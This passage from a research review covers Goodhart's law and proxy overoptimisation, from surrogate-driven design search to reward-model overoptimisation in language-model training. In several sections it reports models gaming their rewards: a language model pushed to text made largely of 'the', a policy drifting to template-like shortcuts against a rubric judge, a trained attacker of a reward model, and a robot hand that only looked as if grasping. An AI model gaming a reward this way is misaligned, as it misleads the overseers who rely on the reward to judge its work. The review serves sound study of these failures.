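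Split-conformal prediction, a common method of attaching error margins to predictions, has the same weakness as R². It measures a surrogate's errors on random candidates and subtracts from each prediction a margin large enough to cover most of those errors. Ma and Zhao used 120 evaluations to set a margin that should fail for 20% of candidates. It failed for 12% to 23% of fresh random candidates, as intended, but for up to 99% of winners from pools of 100. A lower limit based on the values of 120 audited winners failed for at most 15%.

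Correcting predictions also worked best at the top of the ranking. In an artificial problem with 12,000 candidates, Ma and Zhao started from perfect predictions and inflated some of them. Correcting the highest predictions first restored an acceptable surrogate after 50 to 530 corrections, while correcting predictions at random did not restore one within 6,400 corrections.

A surrogate can save a lot of work if someone checks the candidates it selects. In a test on NAS-Bench-201, a surrogate selected one architecture from every 100, and only that one was trained. This found architectures in the top 1% with 25 times fewer evaluations than random selection. After including the training labels and the audit, the reduction was 14-fold for a search that found 100 such architectures. More sophisticated searches without a pre-trained surrogate would narrow this gap. When nobody checked, a surrogate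 trained on the worse half of the gradient-boosting settings selected one with a predicted value of 0.43 and an actual value of 0.34. The actual value fell short of the best setting's by 38% of the full range of values.

### Gradient ascent on Design-Bench

Ma and Zhao used surrogates to choose from pools of existing candidates. Offline design of molecules, proteins and materials often uses gradient ascent instead, which constructs new candidates and can move much further from the data. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) reports that designs optimised in this way "fool" the surrogate into predicting a high value. Kim and colleagues call this failure objective hacking.

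Design-Bench is a set of eight offline design problems. In most of them, Trabucco and colleagues withheld the best designs from the training data to leave room for improvement. Their simplest method is gradient ascent on a fitted neural network, with 200 steps from each of the 128 best training designs. The table shows the true scores of the resulting designs on a scale where 0 is the worst design in the full dataset and 1 is the best.

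| Problem | Best training design | Best of 128 new designs | Median new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA binding, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.609 |
| DNA binding, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.474 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.476 |
| Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.134 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.509 |

On the Ant problem, which involves the size, position and orientation of a simulated robot's limbs, the search started from the best designs available. After 200 steps, the best of the 128 results scored only about half as much as the best starting design. On ChEMBL, a drug-discovery problem, the best new molecule scored 0.307 on average, compared with 0.605 for the best training molecule, though the results varied widely between runs.

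On four of the eight problems, however, the best of the 128 new designs beat the best training design. The largest improvement was for eight-letter DNA sequences. The training data included half of the roughly 65,000 possible sequences, so the search could never get far from a measured one. For ten-letter sequences, the training data included only 50,000 of about a million, and the median new design was barely better than the best training design.

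Reporting the best of 128 designs also makes the method look safer than it is. This measure is fair for a laboratory that can test all 128, but someone who can build only one design can't know which one is best. The median is closer to what they should expect. For the D'Kitty robot, the median was far below the starting designs, even though the best result was nearly as good as before.

Trabucco and colleagues point out that staying close to the data isn't a complete solution, since the best designs typically lie in the tail of the dataset's distribution. Searching further from the data can work if the goal has a suitable structure. In their toy example, the goal was to maximize −x² − y², and gradient ascent found a better point than any in the data by combining good values of x with good values of y. But with real goals, a small change to a design can have a large effect. Slightly rotating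 one of the D'Kitty robot's legs greatly reduces its performance, and replacing a single atom can change a drug's properties.

Taking more optimization steps can improve the candidate further, but it can also exploit the model's errors more. Trabucco and colleagues had no way to choose the number of steps without access to the true scores, so they fixed it at 200 and left a better rule to future work.

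*Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a network's predictions become erratic away from the data because small changes in its parameters can alter them greatly there. *Diversity By Design* (Yao, Gee and Bastani, 2025) notes that optimisers tend to concentrate on a small region of designs. Testing many candidates then gives less protection, because designs from one region are likely to share the same error. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) introduced conservative surrogates, which are trained to avoid overestimating unfamiliar designs near the data. Its best design scored 0.944 on the Ant problem in Design-Bench.

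### How far the benchmark scores can be trusted

Some of the "true" scores in Design-Bench come from another learned model. For superconductors, Trabucco and colleagues used a random forest trained on the full dataset, whose rank correlation with held-out measurements was about 0.92. The corresponding figure for ChEMBL was only 0.71. A high score for a new superconductor therefore shows agreement between two models rather than a measured critical temperature. The Ant and D'Kitty scores come from physical simulations, and the DNA scores come from laboratory measurements of every possible sequence, so these scores are better evidence about whether optimization exploits a model's errors.

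This weakness is common in scientific design. Kim and colleagues list 20 scientific design problems in their review. Twelve use a learned model as the judge, including nine of the 12 protein problems, and only the two DNA problems have measurements for every possible design. They consider evaluations with approximate judges less convincing. Trabucco and colleagues tried a green fluorescent protein problem that also used a learned model as the judge, but left it out of their final benchmark because most methods, including gradient ascent, scored almost exactly the same.

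Evidence from laboratories is harder to interpret. Ma and Zhao cite a project that used machine learning to screen millions of candidate crystals for predicted stability. Those rankings guided an autonomous laboratory that reportedly made dozens of new compounds within weeks. Independent researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of these compounds had been misidentified or were already known.

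The case is a good reason to have experts check the top picks, but it isn't clear evidence that the search selected for errors in the stability model. A laboratory can misidentify what it has made even if the model was right about the intended compound. To separate the two problems, researchers would have to measure the stability of the highest-ranked crystals and of a random sample, and compare the model's errors in the two groups.

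## When the error only wastes effort and when it does harm

As selection on a faulty proxy strengthens, the goal can keep rising, stall or fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible courses: a steady rise, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and a fall from the start. Which one occurs depends on the error e in M = G + e, especially how often it is very large and how it relates to the goal.

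### Independent normal error

Suppose that the goal and the error are independent and that both follow normal distributions with mean 0. A candidate with proxy value m and goal value g must have an error of m − g, and the density of this combination is proportional to

exp(−g² / 2Var(G)) · exp(−(m − g)² / 2Var(e))

Completing the square in g gives another bell curve, whose mean is

average of G given M = m: m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e))

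The fraction, called the shrinkage factor, lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every m, so an extra point of proxy raises the expected goal value as much at the extreme as in the middle. The table shows the winner's average goal value when the goal has a variance of 1.

| Variance of the error | Shrinkage factor | Best of 1,000 | Best of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.24 | 4.86 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.29 | 3.44 |
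| 9 | 0.1 | 1.03 | 1.54 |

Optimising a proxy that is nine parts noise to one part goal still keeps increasing the goal, but it takes more effort. An optimiser that shifts the distribution as efficiently as possible needs twice as many nats as it would without noise to reach a given goal value if the factor is 0.5, and ten times as many if it is 0.1. If the goal falls, the cause must therefore be something other than this noise.

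El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected candidates still tends to zero as the selected share shrinks, though extremely slowly. The highest scores lie close together, so noise accounts for most of the differences between them. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because the goal rises without limit anyway.

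### How the tail of the error decides

Other error distributions can behave very differently. Suppose each candidate is worth either 0 or 1. The table shows how many times more likely a candidate worth 1 is to get a given score than a candidate worth 0. The power-law error has a density proportional to 1/x^3.5.

| Score | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Exponential error, mean 1 | Power-law error |
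|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 13,360 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | about 10⁴³ | 2.7 | 1.04 |

With normal error, the higher the score, the stronger the evidence that a candidate is good. With exponential error, all scores above a certain point provide equally strong evidence. With power-law error, the evidence weakens as scores become very high. For example, a score of 100 requires an error of 99 for a good candidate or 100 for a bad one, and these errors are almost equally likely.

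El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyzed a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential error, the average goal value rises to a plateau, which is 0.90 if the error averages 0.1 and 0.58 if it averages 1. With power-law error, the average goal value rises at first and then falls back to 0.5, the average for a random choice.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a Goodhart effect weak when the correlation among the top candidates is zero, so further selection is useless, and strong when the correlation is negative, so further selection does harm. The strong effect occurs because power-law errors tend to overshoot. With an exponent of 3.5, errors of at least x average 1.67x. Worse candidates need larger errors to pass the threshold and then exceed it by more, so the highest scores go to slightly worse candidates.

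Majka and El-Mhamdi instead call an effect weak if the average goal value stays below its maximum, and strong only if it falls to its minimum. The power-law example is therefore strong by the first definition but weak by theirs.

The tail of the goal matters too. If the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates approaches 1, because a very high score then usually belongs to a very good candidate. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation turns negative, but sometimes only under very strict selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the harm appeared only when selection kept about one candidate in four million.

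Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that, for independent errors, the average goal value never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of the goal, if and only if the error's density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. Normal and exponential errors meet this condition, and heavy-tailed errors do not. They also proved that if the goal is bounded and the error's log-density flattens out in the tail, the average goal value eventually returns to its overall average as the score rises.

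This result bears on a question that El-Mhamdi and Hoang left open. They computed the case of log-normal error numerically and found that the goal rose, fell and then rose to a new high, but they warned that the computation might be unreliable. Any second rise must be temporary, because the log-density of a log-normal error flattens out.

### Simulations with best-of-n

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved similar theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and tested them by simulation. They drew goal values with a standard deviation of 2 and added independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 in all but one case. They then picked the candidate with the highest sum from n candidates, with n ranging from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials for each n. The goal values followed either a normal distribution or a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has a somewhat heavier tail.

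When the error was normal, the goal rose steadily with n. The heavy-tailed errors were log-normal or followed t-distributions with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom. In five of the six pairings of these errors with the two goals, the goal rose at first, then began to decline at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, it kept rising until about the end of the range. When the error followed a Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance, selection never did significantly better than a random choice.

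The correlation between proxy and goal across all candidates was 0.89 in every case with finite variance. An ordinary test of the proxy would therefore have given the same result for the cases that kept improving the goal and the cases that ended up lowering it.

Gui and colleagues ran a larger simulation, with n up to 512 and six levels of correlation. Errors from t-distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom made the goal fall at every correlation level. With 30 degrees of freedom, the goal had not yet fallen at n = 512, although the theorem implies it eventually must. The gain over a random choice shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At n = 512 this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but still 0.81 for ν = 30. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence that the error has a light tail.

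### Large rewards at almost no KL divergence

Developers often add a penalty for KL divergence to the reward to keep the trained model close to the original. Kwa and colleagues proved that this does not rule out failure when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, any target average and any limit on KL divergence, however small, another distribution stays within the limit and has an average score above the target.

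Making extremely high scores slightly less rare can raise the average score with little change to the distribution. Suppose that a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average and requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the probability of a score above one million to one in 100,000 adds at least as much and requires only 0.0003 nats. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution, a gain of 10 points would require at least 50 nats.

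A model changed in this way behaves almost exactly as before, so if the goal is light-tailed, the goal's average barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem proves that such models exist, but whether training finds one depends on the training method. By contrast, relaxing the penalty raises the goal without limit if the goal and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit.

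In a small experiment, Kwa and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter language model on a reward with an artificial, heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" occurred. The training program adjusted the penalty to keep the KL divergence near a target. At first, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often. Later, its text consisted largely of that word, while its reward exceeded one billion.

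Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping their signs. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward, which came from a stronger reward model, rose at first and then collapsed. The transformation doesn't change how the answers rank, so best-of-n would pick the same answer with or without it. Heavy-tailed scores are therefore dangerous for methods that average scores, as reinforcement learning does.

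### Errors that depend on the goal

Most of these guarantees assume that the error is independent of the goal. If the size of the error varies with the goal, even normally distributed errors can do harm. Suppose that half of all answers are good and worth 1, and the other half are bad and worth −1. The errors average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones, perhaps because the reward model has seen fewer bad answers. An answer that scores 1 is 3.3 times as likely to be good as bad. To score 6, a good answer would need an error of five standard deviations, while a bad one would need only three and a half, so an answer with that score is about 290 times as likely to be bad as good.

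Gui and colleagues proved that when errors are normal and their variance depends on the goal value, the winner's goal value approaches whichever value has the largest error variance as selection gets stronger. If that is the lowest value, strong selection does worse than a random choice. In four of six simulations where errors were larger for worse candidates, the winner's goal value had begun to fall by n = 512 candidates. The proxy in one of those four simulations still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

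Kwa and colleagues give an example with a milder result. The goal follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with variance 4 if the goal lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Under strong selection, the average goal value approaches 1, not 0 as they state, because the highest scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, where candidates worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Their main point still holds, because the average goal value stops growing even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero for every goal value.

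El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the average goal value of the selected candidates falls without limit as selection strengthens, even though the error has the same mean and variance for every goal value. Only the tail of the error varies, and it is heavier for worse candidates, so the highest scores come from ever worse candidates.

Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption of independence in two families of distributions. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal with covariance c. If the goal has the larger variance, its average among candidates with M > m grows in proportion to m, with the factor

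(Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(e) + 2c)

When c = 0, this is the ordinary shrinkage factor. Dependence changes how fast the goal rises but cannot make a rising goal start to fall, because the relation between two jointly normal variables is linear over the whole range.

In the second family, the goal follows an exponential distribution, whose minimum is zero, and the error tends to be larger when the goal is smaller. The error's density falls off as 1/x^b. Among candidates with M > m, the average goal value shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), so doubling m divides the average by 4 if b = 3 and by 16 if b = 5. A lighter tail makes the average fall faster, the opposite of what happens with independent errors. The harm from selection therefore depends on more than the error's tail.

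### An insufficient model against the theorems

When a model is insufficient, its error is a function of the same features as its prediction, so there is no reason to expect independence. In the cubic example, where the goal is x − 0.05x³ and the fitted line is 0.85x, the error is

e = 0.05x³ − 0.15x

The value of x determines both the goal and the error, yet the correlation between them is only −0.14. Least squares has also made the error uncorrelated with the proxy. With Var(G) = 0.7375, Var(e) = 0.015 and c = −0.015, the formula for jointly normal variables gives a factor of exactly 1. Someone who looked only at variances and covariances would therefore expect each extra point of proxy to bring one extra point of goal, at any level of selection.

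The theorems about independent heavy-tailed error give a different wrong answer for the example, where the error is heavy-tailed because it contains x³. Zhang and colleagues describe tails by a parameter θ, where the probability of exceeding t shrinks roughly like exp(−t^θ) and θ below 1 means a heavy tail. A normal variable has θ = 2, and raising it to the power κ reduces θ to 2/κ, so its cube has θ = 2/3. If this error were independent of a light-tailed goal, strong selection would return the goal to its average of zero.

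What actually happens is worse than either prediction. If selection keeps all candidates with x above t, their average goal value is

(average x of those kept) · (0.9 − 0.05t²)

The average goal value is 1.68 for the top 1%, about −0.04 for the top 1 in 100,000 and −5.5 for the top 1 in a billion, and it keeps falling without limit as selection gets stricter. The effect is strong by both definitions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be, based on their bounded goal with power-law error. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.99, which the line has, means keeping at least the top 14%. The rule is cautious for the cubic example, where the average goal value keeps improving until selection keeps only about the top 1.2%.

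The proxy is light-tailed, since 0.85x follows a normal distribution. The heavy tails of the goal and the error cancel when they are added. Kwa and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote, but call it unusual and do not expect it in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it may well happen, and that the upper tail of the error would then be essentially the lower tail of the goal. Their view is more plausible for models that are too simple. Such a model leaves out the fastest-growing terms, so its predictions have a lighter tail than the goal, and the error contains the omitted terms.

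One advantage of a light-tailed proxy, proved by Kwa and colleagues, is that a limit on KL divergence also limits the average proxy value. It does not necessarily limit the loss in the goal. Suppose that one output in 10,000 moves to around x = 100. This uses about 0.5 nats of KL divergence and raises the average proxy value by less than 0.01, but it lowers the average goal value by 5. An efficient optimiser of the proxy would not make this change, because shifting the whole distribution by 1 uses the same KL divergence and raises the average proxy value by 0.85. That shift also raises the average goal value by 0.80. In the example, then, the loss becomes unbounded only as the KL limit grows.

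The loss also requires a goal with no lowest value. If the worst possible outcome were worth −4, for example, strong selection would bring the average down towards −4 but not below it.

### What the tails of real reward models reveal

The tail of the error is hard to observe, because measuring the error requires knowing the goal. Kwa and colleagues therefore looked at the tail of the reward. They used two open reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences, and one of the two to score 16,000 texts generated by a chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal, except for one model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

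They also searched for token sequences with exceptionally high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats, and doing so would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Catastrophic Goodhart requires far larger gains for far less divergence, though the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

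Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed reward as strong evidence that the error is light-tailed. The cubic example shows why this inference is unsafe when the model is insufficient. Kwa and colleagues also note that independent light-tailed errors should not make the goal fall, yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier observed such falls with small reward models, and they favor the explanation that the errors depend on the goal.

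Estimates of a tail are also imprecise. A common method, the Hill estimator, takes the k largest values and averages how far their logarithms lie above the logarithm of the next largest. If the tail follows a power law, the standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √k, which is 10% of the estimate for k = 100 and 32% for k = 10. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which applies the estimator to the rewards for each prompt, notes that using only the few highest values keeps the estimate within the tail but makes it noisy, while using more brings in values from the body of the distribution.

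The tail can also change with the source of the answers. Zhang and colleagues report that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a model to attack a reward model with token sequences that need not make sense, the rewards developed a heavy upper tail that a sample taken before optimisation would not have shown.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because the true goal cannot be written down and the tail of the error is therefore unknowable. They consider the strong effect a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on optimisation. But they acknowledge that the theorems they rely on cover only specific families of distributions, and for some tasks people can check the goal directly.

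Gui and colleagues used such tasks to measure how well the highest-scoring answers met the goal. They examined 65 pairs of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers per prompt whose correctness was known. In six pairs, all involving programming tasks, the four highest-scoring answers were on average worse than a random answer. This measure of the top answers ranked a case where limiting n would help on held-out data above one where it would not 98% of the time. The figure for ordinary ranking accuracy was 97%. For the spread of the highest scores, which can be calculated without knowing the goal, it was 36%, below the 50% expected by chance.

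Even this measurement is valid only for pools up to the size tested, because a defect too rare to matter much among 32 answers can still determine which answer wins in a much larger pool.

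## Measurements on reward models for language models

Researchers have to measure a goal repeatedly during optimisation to see it fall while its proxy rises. When the goal is how much people like a chatbot's answers, each measurement requires many human comparisons. Gao and colleagues considered this too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. Many later experiments use the same design.

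### A gold model in place of people

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI system trained on human preferences. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote two answers to each prompt, drawn from a broad range of written instructions, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 comparisons this way, held back 10% for testing, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised the answers against each proxy and recorded the gold score as they went, setting the unoptimised model's average score to zero.

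The gold score first rose and then fell, both with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines how fast the score rises, and β how strongly the curve bends down. With best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, the score declines more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The cubic example gives a similar curve, d(1.20 − 0.14d²), for the most efficient optimiser.

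Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right for very small d, because its slope at zero is infinite. Both formulas imply that the gold score eventually falls without limit, which no experiment of this size could confirm.

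The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the choices for a single prompt are erratic. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a small proxy and 10 candidates, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". With 100 to 1,000 candidates, it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). With 30,000 candidates, it was a sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55.

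Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimisation. When Gao and colleagues trained every proxy on the same 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly, and roughly linearly, with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

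More data also raised the gold score and weakened the decline, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance, because they had too little information rather than too few training steps. When Gao and colleagues trained some proxies for four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons, the loss on held-out comparisons was 0.684, compared with 0.686 after a single pass and 0.693 for random guessing, and the gold score didn't improve. A single pass through 8,000 comparisons, which takes the same number of steps, lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially better gold score.

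### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's four effects. The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d. If independent normal noise were the only problem, the gold score would also be a straight line in d, with a smaller slope, so they attribute the difference between the two slopes to regressional Goodhart. They attribute the bend in the gold score, and hence β, mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation moves the answers out of the distribution on which the proxy was trained. They do not expect adversarial effects, because the models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

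This is an inference from the shape of the curves, because the study did not examine where the proxies' errors lay. Noise could also produce a fall if it were heavy-tailed or larger for worse answers, but the labels in this experiment contained none, because the gold score is a fixed function of the text and the answer with the higher score always won. Any error in a proxy's ranking therefore reflects something it failed to learn from its comparisons.

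A causal explanation is also possible. Longer answers may be better only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case adding words does not improve them. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of both causal and extremal Goodhart, and expect the causal effect to resemble the regressional one. The causal explanation does not fit the best-of-n results well. Best-of-n picks among answers that the unchanged model would have written, so the longer answers should still tend to be more informative. If that tendency disappears at extreme lengths, the failure is extremal. Reinforcement learning changes how the model writes, so a causal effect could contribute to its results.

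Extremal Goodhart is thus the most plausible explanation, and the failure looks more like model insufficiency than regime change. The gold model has the same architecture as the proxies, so a large enough proxy could in principle reproduce it, and training on more comparisons of the same kind reduced the decline. But the largest proxy was only half the size of the gold model, so the experiment does not show whether the decline would disappear.

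More direct evidence comes from *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which calculates how much errors matter in different parts of the ranking. The paper assumes that the proxy puts some answers in the wrong order and that reinforcement learning uses a KL penalty. An answer's weight in the result then grows exponentially with its proxy rank. For example, if the proxy reverses the order of the best 40% of answers, the paper's formula gives an average true rank that rises from 0.5 to about 0.70 at a KL divergence of 0.9 nats, then declines towards 0.6, because the answer the proxy ranks highest is the worst in that group. If the proxy instead reverses the worst 40%, the average rank keeps rising towards 1.

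They then measured such errors in rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and was also the gold judge. The initial rubrics agreed with the judge on 66.2% of answer pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger model, counting ties as errors.

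In long training runs with the initial rubrics, the model's win rate peaked early and then fell rapidly. Zhang and colleagues revised the rubrics by comparing several varied pairs of excellent answers. Agreement rose by 7.6 percentage points on the stronger pairs and by 3.6 on the weaker ones, and the win rate began to fall much later. The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the tail, because agreement improved on both sets of pairs, but it fits the calculation well.

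### What a synthetic gold model cannot show

A gold model can measure the difference between the proxy and the gold score, but not the difference between the gold score and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. For example, a robotic hand in an earlier experiment learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. People approved of this, so a gold model trained on their judgements would also give it a high score. A similar problem occurred on a small scale with the riddle, where the gold model scored the sentence about potholes above the correct answer.

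The gold model and the proxies have the same architecture, so they may also share mistakes, which would make the proxies look more robust than they are. Human judgement may be harder to imitate than a neural network. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats human preferences as a reward function that generally lies outside the class of functions a developer can fit. The proxy would then be misspecified no matter how much data it was trained on.

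Later gold models are far from perfect substitutes for people. The 8-billion-parameter gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) agreed with 75.2% of held-out human preferences. Some of the disagreement reflects inconsistency among people, but measurements with such a model cannot establish whether people would see the decline at the same point.

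### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on recorded preferences. For each comparison, they raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. The logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model serves as an implicit reward.

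Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three direct alignment methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the permitted KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. With loose constraints, models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

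Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. Different procedures can therefore produce similar curves, so a curve's shape alone is weak evidence about its cause.

Rafailov and colleagues offer limited data as an explanation. The recorded comparisons cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, and the training objective often doesn't determine the probabilities of the rest. Suppose that there are three possible answers, and that the data contain two comparisons between the first and the second, with each winning once. The objective requires only that these two end up equally likely. A model can satisfy it by giving each of them 50%, or by giving each 1% and the third answer 98%, although nobody judged the third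 answer. In a small artificial problem with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data.

Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues also found no discernible relation between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the quality of the summaries. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports a similar result for reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. These do better on validation tests than models that only give an answer, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers train against them.

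### A cheap judge and an expensive one

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed the same pattern with current models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini to judge whether its answers met a rubric's criteria. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Both GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded these answers. They used Claude only for testing because it cost 20 times as much.

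The gold score rose to a peak of 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

A judge that is always too strict or too generous by the same amount would shift a curve up or down but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the gold judge's errors could change as the answers change, but they consider this unlikely because the answers became more uniform and template-like late in training, as one would expect if the model had found shortcuts. Many training rubrics contained generic criteria, such as being well organised, which a model can satisfy in the same superficial way on every prompt.

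The two judges applied the same criteria to the same test answers, so the growing gap reflects disagreement over whether the answers met those criteria. A rubric that leaves out something important would cause a further failure that this comparison cannot measure.

### Learned verifiers against execution

Computer programs offer a better gold standard because researchers can run them. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, used short programs made from six arithmetic operations, such as adding 1 or squaring. A program's gold reward was the share of eight test inputs for which it gave the right output. The proxy was a linear function of the program's length and how often each operation and each adjacent pair of operations occurred. For each of 60 tasks, they fitted this function to 1,000 random programs with known rewards.

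Randomly chosen programs earned an average gold reward of 0.079. When Reddy and Karmakar ran all 2,048 candidates and picked the best, the reward rose to 0.831. When they picked with the linear formula instead, the gold reward peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048, while the predicted reward kept rising. This is close to a pure case of model insufficiency, because the rewards contained no noise and the rules linking a program to its reward were the same everywhere, but counts of operations and neighbouring pairs cannot fully represent what a program does.

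A larger replication, with ten operations and about 10 billion possible programs, gave a milder result. Reddy and Karmakar had registered a prediction that the gold reward would collapse with the linear formula, but it only levelled off, at 0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096. With a stronger proxy, built from decision trees and 359 features, the gold reward rose from 0.056 to 0.357 over the whole range. However, its share of the gold reward that execution could achieve fell from 94% with few candidates to 59% with 4,096.

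Reddy and Karmakar also had language models judge real Python programs without running them. Choosing programs with a weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, achieved 84% of the reward that choosing by execution would have with two candidates per problem, and 73% with 32. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the decline from 86% to 82% was not statistically significant. The weaker judge made large errors even on programs that were not written to deceive it. Among 32 ordinary attempts at each problem, the program it overrated most received a score that was too high by 0.53 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Finding that program required the true results, so this figure shows how wrong the judge can be, not how wrong its actual choice usually is. The judge underrated programs that another model had written to mislead it, mostly because these programs turned out to work.

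Selecting the best of 32 candidates applies weak optimization pressure. When Reddy and Karmakar used reinforcement learning against a fixed learned reward model, the proxy reward rose while the reward from executing the programs fell by 90%.

### Length as a simple learned feature

Answer length is the best-documented feature that reward models overvalue. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of preferences and used each to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. To separate length from other features, they grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. They also trained models with a reward based only on length. The table gives win rates against the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by other language models.

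| Preference data | Correlation of reward with length | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human judgements) | 0.72 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange (votes) | 0.55 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (synthetic) | 0.67 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

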